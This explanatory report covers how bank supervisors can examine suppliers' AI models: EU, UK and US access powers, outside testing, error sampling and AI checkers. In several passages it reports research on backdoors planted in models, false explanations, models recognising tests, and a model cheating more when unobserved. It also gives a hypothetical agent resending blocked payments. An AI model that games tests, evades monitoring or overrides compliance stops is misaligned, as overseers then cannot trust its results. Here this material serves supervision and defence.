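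Queries are even less reliable when a supplier is deliberately hiding something. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company could build in a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the secret turn a refusal into an approval by making tiny changes to an application. The paper proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that no practical set of queries can distinguish such a model from one without a backdoor. For one simple type of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. There is no evidence that a bank's supplier has done this, but the proof shows that testing a finished model may not be enough, so examiners sometimes need to check how the supplier built it.

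A dishonest supplier could also give false reasons for a model's decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race but blames their shoes. They prove that a company running a model on its own servers can always invent a plausible explanation for a single decision. An examiner can catch the lie by finding two explanations that contradict each other, but this may take a great many queries.

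Logs record what happened in real cases, including the model version used and its inputs. An examiner can use them to reconstruct the decision to refuse the woman months later. The vendor may delete logs after 30 days unless the contract requires it to keep them longer, so the bank has to arrange this in advance.

Documentation covers how the developer built and tested the model and what weaknesses the developer found. Because the supplier writes it, it is useful to an examiner mainly as a set of claims to check. For example, if the developer tested the model only on English documents, a bank whose loan documents are in Portuguese needs to run its own tests.

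Training data can show whose records a model learned from. A vendor's credit score may work badly for recent immigrants because its training data included hardly any of them. Nobody could read all of a foundation model's training data, but an examiner could have the developer search it, for example for the public set of old mortgage decisions that a bank used to validate the agent. If the model saw those decisions in training, it may have memorised some of them, and the bank's test results would then overstate how well the agent performs on new applicants.

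With the weights and code, an examiner can run a fixed copy of the model, study its internal calculations and retrain it slightly to see whether unwanted behaviour emerges. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need this kind of access as well as information about how the developer built the model. It points out that methods that use a model's internals are more efficient at finding inputs that make it fail than methods based on queries alone.

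The value of such deep access depends on the model. A vendor's credit-scoring model may be a table or a few hundred decision trees, and an examiner who obtained the file could check it within days. A bank examiner would learn very little from the weights of a foundation model, since even specialists struggle to interpret them. Supervisors would probably gain more from access to a fixed version of the model, advance notice of changes, the developer's full test results and permission to run thousands of test cases.

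### What EU law puts into contracts

The ECB already has some direct power over suppliers. The 2013 regulation that made it a bank supervisor lets it demand information from companies to which banks have outsourced work, and inspect their premises in the countries it covers. These powers would apply to a vendor in Frankfurt that scores loan applicants for a bank, but it is less clear that they would apply to a developer in California whose model the vendor uses.

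DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, adds rights through banks' contracts. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, as well as the right to copy relevant documents. Other required terms cover service levels, moving data elsewhere, continuity and ending the contract, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. A bank that can't get these terms shouldn't use the service for such a function, which gives even a small bank some leverage with a large supplier.

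This protection depends on how the bank classifies the service. If it treats an AI lending assistant as a productivity tool, the contract can leave out the strongest audit rights. If staff later come to depend on the assistant, the contract will be inadequate. Supervisors can question the classification, but they first have to notice that staff have become dependent on the assistant.

The rights are also harder to use further down the supply chain. Under detailed EU rules from 2025, a supplier that subcontracts part of a critical service must ensure that the subcontractor grants the same rights of access and audit. If the model developer counts as a subcontractor, the supplier has to obtain those rights from it. The EU's financial authorities also wanted to set specific requirements for how banks monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected that part of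 their draft because DORA gave them no mandate for it. Banks must still keep an overall view of subcontracting risks for critical services, as Machado notes.

In July 2025, the ECB published a guide on how it expects banks to apply DORA to cloud computing. In Machado's summary, banks should rely less on technology that only one cloud provider offers, have tested alternatives for critical services, and consider the risks of several layers of subcontractors. The guide sets out expectations and good practices rather than new law. It is relevant to foundation models because most of them run in the cloud, but it was written for computing services. A bank that moves an AI agent to another developer's model would have to validate the agent again because its recommendations change, whereas moving a database to another provider should leave its contents unchanged.

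A supervisor could use these contractual rights to ask a developer for test results or a list of recent changes, but no EU supervisor has announced doing so for an AI model. The contract would govern only the examiner's access and would not oblige the developer to produce an explanation that nobody has.

### Direct oversight of critical providers in the EU

DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. On 18 November 2025, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, published their first list of critical providers. They started from the registers where financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). According to Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers*,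 the criteria include how much harm a large failure would cause, how important the supplier's customers are and how heavily they rely on it. Regulators also consider how easily customers could switch to another supplier.

The list has 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups them into large cloud providers, data centres, network companies and makers of technology for financial firms. The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. It does not include any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

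Officials told a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, Business Quarter reports. Marc Andries, who helps to direct the oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that the oversight could eventually extend to AI companies. DORA allows a supplier to ask for designation, so an interested developer would not have to wait for the authorities to act. A developer might want designation because it could reassure banks, and because one overseer may be easier to deal with than dozens.

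One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical provider. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and issue recommendations. Teams that include national supervisors help with the examinations. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, practical oversight starts in 2026.

A provider that withholds information or blocks an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total, which it might choose to pay to protect a valuable secret.

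A provider does not face the penalty just for rejecting a recommendation. It has to explain why, and the overseer can make a poor explanation public. As a last resort, national supervisors can then order banks to suspend or stop using the service. That threat is severe, but carrying it out would also hurt the banks, especially if several depended on the same model and had no replacement ready.

The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider agrees and the country's authorities don't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The same would apply to an American AI developer with a sales office in Dublin but its model weights, engineers and training records in San Francisco.

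The overseers can reach some AI services without designating the developer. If a bank buys a model through Google Cloud or Microsoft, the overseer can examine how that company secures the service, handles incidents and introduces changes. However, DORA concerns technology risk and does not require the overseer to judge whether a model predicts defaults well. Designating OpenAI would help a supervisor find out whether an unannounced update could disrupt 50 banks, but the banks and their own supervisors would still have to find out whether the update made lending decisions worse.

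### Who can use the AI Act's powers

The EU's AI Act gives authorities stronger rights to examine AI systems, but divides those rights between different bodies. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most credit scoring of individuals, national market surveillance authorities can see the documentation and the data sets used to train and test the system. They can also demand the source code if they need it to check compliance and other tests have not been enough. For systems that banks use in their financial services, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor, although a country can choose another body.

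The ECB can't use the EU AI Act to demand a vendor's training data because it is not a market surveillance authority. National authorities that supervise banks must, however, pass on findings that could matter for the ECB's work. Clancy (2024), in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, reported a policymaker's warning that the Commission's role under the Act could conflict with the ECB's regulation of model risk.

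The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers over the foundation models themselves. It can require developers to hand over documents and can evaluate a model directly, including by asking for access to source code. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

A national supervisor can get information about a foundation model through the AI Office. Suppose it is investigating the car-loan agent and can't finish because the developer refuses to share information about its model. The supervisor can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office can compel the developer to provide the information, and it must give the supervisor whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This is probably the best legal route for tracing a single loan decision back to the model behind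 it.

The route is still narrow. It is for checking whether a high-risk system complies with the AI Act, so it would not help with a fraud model, which the Act does not treat as high-risk. The AI Office, rather than the bank supervisor, decides what is relevant. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the EU has also revised the Act's compliance timetable through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. No bank supervisor is known to have used the route.

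### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a similar system for direct oversight under a 2023 law. The Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but for more than 18 months they did not apply to any supplier.

Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, that it was unclear why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers". It recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI.

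The Bank of England rejected that description. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in a way that posed a risk to the whole system, though it expected risks to grow, perhaps quickly. The Treasury said that it was gathering evidence and that existing rules already required firms to manage technology risks (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

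The first designations, made on 13 July 2026, cover European or British subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They meet the Committee's demand on cloud providers but leave out specialist AI developers. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that the Committee's chair welcomed the decision and said the Committee would now watch how regulators apply the regime.

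Designated suppliers must follow six broad rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the principles for financial firms. One requires them to be open with regulators. They must also test their resilience, report serious incidents and assess their own compliance every year. Regulators can demand information, commission an expert review and give orders. They can publicly censure a supplier or, in an extreme case, ban it from serving financial firms, but they can't fine it.

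Oversight covers only the services whose failure could threaten the financial system. If Microsoft's data storage meets that test but its AI service does not, regulators can examine the storage closely and have much less power over the AI. Whether a service meets the test depends on how banks use it, so regulators need to know which critical functions rely on it before they can decide whether they may oversee it.

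Adding an AI developer would take time. HM Treasury (2024) expected about six months between a recommendation from regulators and a final decision. A recommendation in December 2026 would therefore lead to a designation around June 2027, and a popular foundation model might change several times before then.

British regulators can also use banks' contracts. The PRA expects contracts for important outsourced services to give the bank and its supervisors rights of access and audit, much as DORA does. The regulators have not announced using either set of powers to examine an AI model.

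### The US Bank Service Company Act

The main American power is much older and comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank pays another company to perform certain services, its federal supervisor can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The authorities don't have to designate the supplier first. The bank must notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever is earlier.

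In principle, US agencies have a stronger tool than supervisors in the EU or the UK. If a vendor calculates credit scores for a US bank, examiners could ask the vendor for its code, as they would ask the bank. The agencies already examine large companies that process payments and run banks' core software.

The Act's list of services is dated. It includes sorting cheques, posting interest and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Credit scoring is quite clearly a statistical function, and an AI agent that reads payslips is arguably doing clerical work. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a developer that may not know about the bank, because it sells access to a general-purpose model to a vendor, which then sells software to the bank.

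A visit to Amazon shows that legal authority doesn't guarantee full access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April to examine its cloud business. An Amazon employee accompanied them, and they could read certain documents on the company's laptops but could not take any away. This was an early visit, and examiners may have had more access on later ones. It concerned cloud computing, and there is no public record of a comparable examination of a foundation model.

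Supervisors have less access to the suppliers of credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. The National Credit Union Administration, their federal supervisor, lacks the power bank supervisors have to examine technology suppliers. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again asked lawmakers to consider granting that power, partly because credit unions increasingly rely on such suppliers for AI. If a vendor sold the same lending model to a bank and a credit union, only the bank's supervisor could examine the vendor directly.

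### Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 European supervisors wanted to study Claude Mythos, an AI model from the American developer Anthropic, but could not get access to it. The model is unusually good at finding security weaknesses in software. A bank can use such a tool to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, but a criminal could use a similar one to break in, so Anthropic gave only selected organisations early access.

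Large US banks were among those with access to Mythos, and by May they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found, according to Burger and Becker of Reuters. Neither euro area banks nor the ECB had access. Lagarde said the ECB was studying defences against attacks that use Mythos, but was at a disadvantage without the model. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and urged them to repair even minor weaknesses quickly.

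The ECB wrote to banks in July. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that in August the three European Supervisory Authorities called for stronger governance and a more consistent approach to cyber risks from advanced AI. The ECB asked every bank it supervises for an action plan by the end of October. In November it was assessing the plans and preparing to share good practices, according to the ECB briefing for finance ministers.

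It is less clear who gained access later. In May, Reuters expected Japan's three largest banks to receive clearance within about two weeks, which would have widened the gap with Europe. In its November account of the action plans, the ECB doesn't mention whether it or any euro area bank had obtained the model by then.

Mythos threatened banks from outside rather than making decisions inside one, so the episode only partly tests supervisors' access. None of the powers described above fitted the case well. DORA's audit clauses apply only through contracts, and the euro area banks had no contract for this model. Anthropic was not a designated provider. The ECB could order banks to prepare, and did so without access to the model, but it could not check for itself how dangerous Mythos was or whether a bank's repairs would withstand it.

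Lack of access would be less of an obstacle with a lending model in one respect, because the supervisor could tell the bank to stop using it. Mythos would still have existed whatever a supervisor ordered a bank to do. The cases are similar in that the developer, which had no obligation to the ECB, decided who could examine its model.

The Bank of England may have a way around this problem. Breeden writes that the Bank works closely with the UK's AI Security Institute on the risks that advanced AI agents pose to financial stability. The institute is a government body that tests leading developers' models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. A bank supervisor could learn a good deal from such a body without building its own laboratory, as long as developers keep cooperating and the tests cover questions that matter to banks.

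### Suppliers' objections

Even suppliers with nothing to hide have commercial reasons to limit access. A credit-scoring company's method may be its main asset, and an examiner who has seen it could later work for a competitor. Supervisors reply that the law binds them to secrecy and that they routinely handle information that could ruin a bank if it leaked. The Basel rules for capital models allow no exemption for trade secrets, and there seems to be little reason to keep the models used in lending decisions much more private than those used to set a bank's capital.

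The security objection is stronger. Anyone who copies a foundation model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. For a model like Mythos, wide access could itself cause harm. But examiners rarely need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a special connection or in a secure room at the developer's offices, so the weights never leave the developer. Amazon's arrangement for the Federal Reserve was a crude version of this. Such arrangements would work better if examiners could choose their own tests and keep the results.

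A supplier may also have to protect its other customers. A cloud host can't let one bank's auditors look through a server that holds another bank's data. DORA lets the parties agree on another way to provide the same assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights.

The number of requests is also a problem. Suppose a developer supplies 100 banks, and each bank sends three auditors for two weeks a year. The auditors would spend 600 weeks a year on this work, much of it on the same questions. Supervisors from several countries might then ask those questions again. To reduce this duplication, the EU and UK authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical providers, Business Quarter reports.

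Banks can reduce the audit work further with a pooled audit, in which several of them send one team and share the results. In the example, a team of 15 working for six weeks would take 90 weeks of work instead of 600, and the banks could afford better specialists. EU rules permit pooled audits. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks and insurers, has already audited large cloud providers, including Google Cloud in 2020. The same method could work for auditing foundation-model developers.

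Certificates from independent auditors cost even less, but they usually cover matters such as who can enter the data centre and how the company handles passwords. An examiner should check what a certificate covers, because a valid one may not cover the quality of the model's output. EU rules do not let banks rely indefinitely on certificates alone for critical services.

Pooled audits have a similar limit, because they can't establish whether a model works for a particular bank's borrowers. They can establish whether the developer controls changes properly, protects customers' data and reports its test results honestly, since the answers are the same for every bank. But one bank may use the model to summarise payslips from salaried employees, and another to assess farmers whose income arrives once a year. The farmers' bank would need to run its own tests, even if the audit team had seen everything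 the developer has.

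## Can a model's outputs be checked without seeing inside it?

A bank that lends to farmers can check whether a foundation model misreads their incomes without having access to the model's weights. It can send the model old loan files and compare the answers with the farmers' accounts. A supervisor can do the same or tell the bank to. This kind of testing works well for a model that makes many similar predictions with clear outcomes. It works less well when serious errors are rare, when no answer is plainly right, or when the model can detect that it is being tested.

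### Testing from outside

The most direct test uses held-out cases, past cases that the model has not seen and whose outcomes the bank knows. To test a vendor's credit score, the bank could take 20,000 car loans from 2023, send the vendor each borrower's details as they stood on the day of the application, and compare the scores with the defaults since then. If those details include payments missed in 2024, the score will look far more accurate than it could have been when the bank had to decide. The sample also leaves out everyone the bank refused, so the test does not show how accurate the score is for them.

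Stress cases are inputs that a tester designs to make the model fail. An examiner could raise one applicant's debts in steps from €5,000 to €50,000 and keep everything else the same. If the estimated risk falls sharply at €30,000, something is probably wrong, and the examiner can see this without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. For a language model, the examiner could reorder the same facts or reword the instructions. The FSB notes that small changes in wording can change such a model's output significantly.

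A bank can also compare the closed model with a simpler one, known in the industry as a challenger. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 applications through both the vendor's model and its own scorecard, and the two agree on 9,200. Staff can then review the 800 applications on which they disagree. The comparison doesn't show which model is right about those 800, or that both are right about the rest. The FSB thinks it helps most when the challenger uses different data or methods, and when there are too few actual outcomes to test against.

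Testing a new model against a simpler one can show that the simpler one is the better choice. The FSB's June 2026 draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and tested it against its existing conventional model. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the conventional one.

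After launch, the bank can keep testing the model by monitoring live results, such as the approval rate, the average score and the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. If the approval rate has stayed between 58% and 62% for two years and jumps to 70% in a week, either the applicants or the model has changed. The bank can tell which by sending the vendor the same 500 old applications every night, since any change in those scores must come from the vendor.

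The FSB's practice on performance covers all of these methods. The FSB suggests that a bank check a model's accuracy, how widely its outputs vary, how well it handles new conditions and extreme inputs, and whether it gives the same answer to the same question on different days. Where possible, the bank should decide what counts as acceptable before it sees the results. This is good advice because managers who have already paid for a model can usually find a reason to accept its error rate, even if it is 4%.

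None of these tests requires the supplier's code, and US guidance has long told banks to rely on them for vendor models they can't inspect. Google goes further, arguing that disclosing a model's code is unnecessary and would discourage suppliers from offering banks their best technology. That may be fair for a card-fraud model, but it is much less convincing where outcomes take a long time to emerge or are open to dispute.

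### Late answers and missing answers

A bank can eventually check a lending model's predictions against whether borrowers defaulted. Suppose it starts using a new model in January 2027 and counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year. It won't have full results for the loans made in 2027 until the end of 2028. Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier warning, but some of those borrowers will catch up, and others who paid on time at first will fall behind later.

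The bank also needs enough loans to test the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a default rate of 3% and 5% of borrowers default. With 1,000 loans, luck is a very unlikely explanation. But if the bank has only 100 loans, it would see five or more defaults about 18% of the time even if the model were accurate.

A summary of a loan file has no single correct answer that the bank can check it against, even later. Two experienced loan officers could write quite different but equally good summaries of the same file. Even people who grade text for research often disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used collections of human ratings of essays, conversations and written answers. In six of these collections, one person's grade matched the rounded average of the other graders only 51% to 73% of the time. If a bank's reviewers disagree that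 often, they could easily miss a fall in the quality of its AI summaries from "good" to "fairly good".

The FSB accepts that testing generative AI takes more human judgement, on qualities such as coherence and relevance, and suggests using experts from several fields. A bank can reduce the need for judgement by separately checking the parts of a model's output that are either right or wrong. If a summary of a farmer's file contains 15 figures, staff can check each one. Before the test, loan officers can also list the facts that the summary must include, such as a drought that halved last year's harvest, and then count how often the model leaves one out. People still have to judge whether the summary as a whole makes the farm sound safer than it is.

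An agent's plan is harder to assess because the agent can reach its goal in a way the bank would never accept. The FSB calls the testing of agents a live area of research for this reason. For example, an agent clearing a backlog of failed payments could resend ones that a compliance officer had stopped, and a test that counts only cleared payments would score this as success. The bank can include ten stopped payments in the test and fail any run in which the agent resends one, but it can't write such checks for harmful steps that nobody has thought of.

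The bank also has to repeat each test, because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If it completes a task correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row (0.9^8). A single successful demonstration to an examiner is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a bank checks 300 outputs and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 outputs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that, which would mean nearly 10,000 serious errors in a million decisions.

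In general, if the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases checked, all correct | Error rate is probably below | Errors this still allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last row shows that a bank must check about 30,000 cases and find no errors to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. This assumes that the cases are a random sample of the bank's real work and that checkers find every error in them. If they find one error, the bank needs about 47,000 cases instead. At five minutes a case, checking 30,000 cases takes 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's working time.

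An overall result can also hide errors in a small group. If farmers make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Even if the model gets all three right, that is compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for farmers. The bank needs a separate sample of farmers, and another for any other group whose files look unusual. Sampling is even less reliable for fraud, because criminals will look for the cases the model gets wrong and send more of them.

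The bank has to start checking again when the supplier changes the model, because 30,000 correct answers from the old version are not evidence about the new one. If a developer released a version every two months, the checking would keep nine or ten people fully occupied. A bank can avoid much of this work by reusing its test cases. If the task is to extract an applicant's income, the correct figures are already on file, and software can compare the new version's answers with them overnight. But if the task is to write summaries, the new version may word every one differently, so people or another AI model have to read them all again.

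Some uses need fewer than 30,000 cases. If an employee checks each extracted figure before anyone relies on it, an error rate of 1% may be tolerable, and 300 cases are a reasonable start. But 300 cases would be a poor basis for letting an agent release payments by itself.

### Using one AI model to check another

Checking thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so many developers and businesses have a second AI model do it. This helps only if the two models don't make the same mistakes.

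Suppose a model gets 2% of cases wrong and a bank uses a second model to check its outputs. If the bank expects the checker to miss 10% of the errors, it expects 0.2% of cases to stay wrong, or 2,000 in a million. But both models may have learned from much the same text, and both may misread the same unusual payslip. If the checker actually misses 60% of the errors, 1.2% of cases stay wrong, or 12,000 in a million, which is six times as many as the bank expects.

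Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how little overlap this takes. If two models answer the same yes-or-no question, with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a checker is wrong in 10%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong in 0.2% of cases. A correlation of only 0.24 raises this to 1.2%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 freely available models and measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' answers.

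The checker also raises false alarms. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 20 errors. A checker with a correlation of 0.24 catches eight of them, misses 12, and flags 88 correct answers. Staff would have to review 96 flagged answers to find eight errors, and would probably start approving them without checking.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026, including a study by Kim and colleagues, suggests that models often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a model marking another's work gave credit for wrong answers that it would have given too, so it overrated models weaker than itself. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. A bank that uses a developer's best model to mark the work of the same developer's cheaper one will probably get scores that are too high.

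Adding more checkers helps less than one would think. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences came with answers from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority view as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

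9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models together carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the same formula, no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, though a unanimous answer might seem almost certain to be right. The panel did no better than its best member. Many of the pairs were ambiguous even to people, and reading a payslip should be easier, so a bank may see less overlap in errors.

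AI models seem especially likely to share each other's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two specialised classifiers with three general-purpose language models on 5,003 grading decisions. On the errors that a classifier made most confidently, more than 85% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same developers repeated these errors too. Some of these "errors" may only mean that AI models and people grade by different standards, but a bank that wants its AI to judge as its loan officers do would still have the same problem.

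Buying the checker from another company is sensible but may not achieve much. Gorbett and colleagues also used models' internal calculations to estimate which claims the models treated as true. By one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly.

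Adding a different kind of check should help more than adding a different brand of AI. Ordinary software can add up the lines of a payslip and compare the total with the salary paid into the applicant's account, and it won't make a language model's mistakes. The bank should let this check stop a case by itself, because it would usually be outvoted if it were one vote on a panel of seven. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes replacing one judge on a panel of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal. The change improved results only where the panel's vote was close, and just 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in such cases.

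Gorbett and colleagues suggest another test that is easy to run and works even when nobody knows the right answer. The bank asks a model whether the applicant earns more than €3,000 a month and, separately, whether the applicant earns €3,000 or less. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them. If the main model and the checker both do this on the same file, the bank has found a shared error. But a model that answers both questions wrongly passes, because its answers don't contradict each other.

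People still need to check a sample of the cases the AI checker has approved. In the example above, 500 approved cases would contain about seven errors if the checker tends to miss the errors the model makes, but only about one if its errors are independent of the model's. Reviewing them would take a few days of staff time and would show whether the checker is worth having. Without that sample, a supervisor has little reason to accept a second AI model as independent validation.

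### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Outside testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A dishonest vendor could similarly program a model to recognise queries from an examiner's account and answer them differently. Even if the vendor is honest, a language model might behave differently in a test, because test files may contain clues that they are artificial, and recent models often detect them. Gradient boosting doesn't raise this further concern, because the model receives the same columns of numbers in a test as in real use.

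In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of AI tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they compared.

Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested, even when nobody asks. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from AISI's work on whether people and software can still monitor AI agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

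A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that investigators examined the model's internal calculations and a judge model scored the results. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, the score indicated that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made it look better or worse than it is.

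A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well because the test seems to be about good behaviour, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

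By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, improving its results if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong. This suggests that a bank should worry more about an agent guessing what a test measures than about it recognising that it is being tested.

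*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on freely available models in which adding or removing their written remarks about being tested changed their answers little, if at all. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

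For a bank, the risk probably depends on the task. There is little reason to expect a model that copies an income figure from a payslip to do it differently in a test. An agent that could finish its work faster by skipping a compliance step is more like the models in these experiments, so a clean test result deserves less trust.

The best remedy is to make tests look like real work. A bank can change the customers' names in past files and run them among the day's live cases, in the same format and through the same software. It has to make sure that these test applications don't lead to real loans or affect anyone's credit record. Like OpenAI, it can also compare the agent's behavior in tests with its logged behavior in use. If the agent skips a step in 1% of tests and 4% of live cases, the bank should act on the live figure.

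### Authorities that ran their own tests

Supervisors have tested outputs themselves, though seldom those of generative AI. The best-known case began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services, one of the supervisors of the Goldman Sachs bank that issued the card, opened an inquiry.

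The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York to see whether women got worse results than men with similar credit records. Its March 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because one was only an authorised user of the other's card.

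With that many applicants, the test could detect small differences. If half were women, a gap of half a percentage point in approval rates would be hard to explain by chance. But comparing people with similar credit records can't show whether the records themselves put women at a disadvantage. If a wife's record is thin because the couple's accounts are in her husband's name, her lower limit counts as justified. The analysis also wasn't designed to show whether the limits matched what people could repay. The department could run it only because the bank had to hand over the data.

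The EBA regularly has banks apply their internal models to the same portfolios, then compares the results. For trading risk, the EBA makes up the portfolios, so differences in the results come from the models rather than from what each bank owns. For loans, supervisors can compare different banks' estimates for the same large company. Suppose eight banks put a company's chance of default at between 0.4% and 0.7%, and a ninth puts it at 0.1%. The ninth bank may know something the others don't, or it may be using an optimistic model that lets it hold less capital, and EU law requires its supervisor to find out which.

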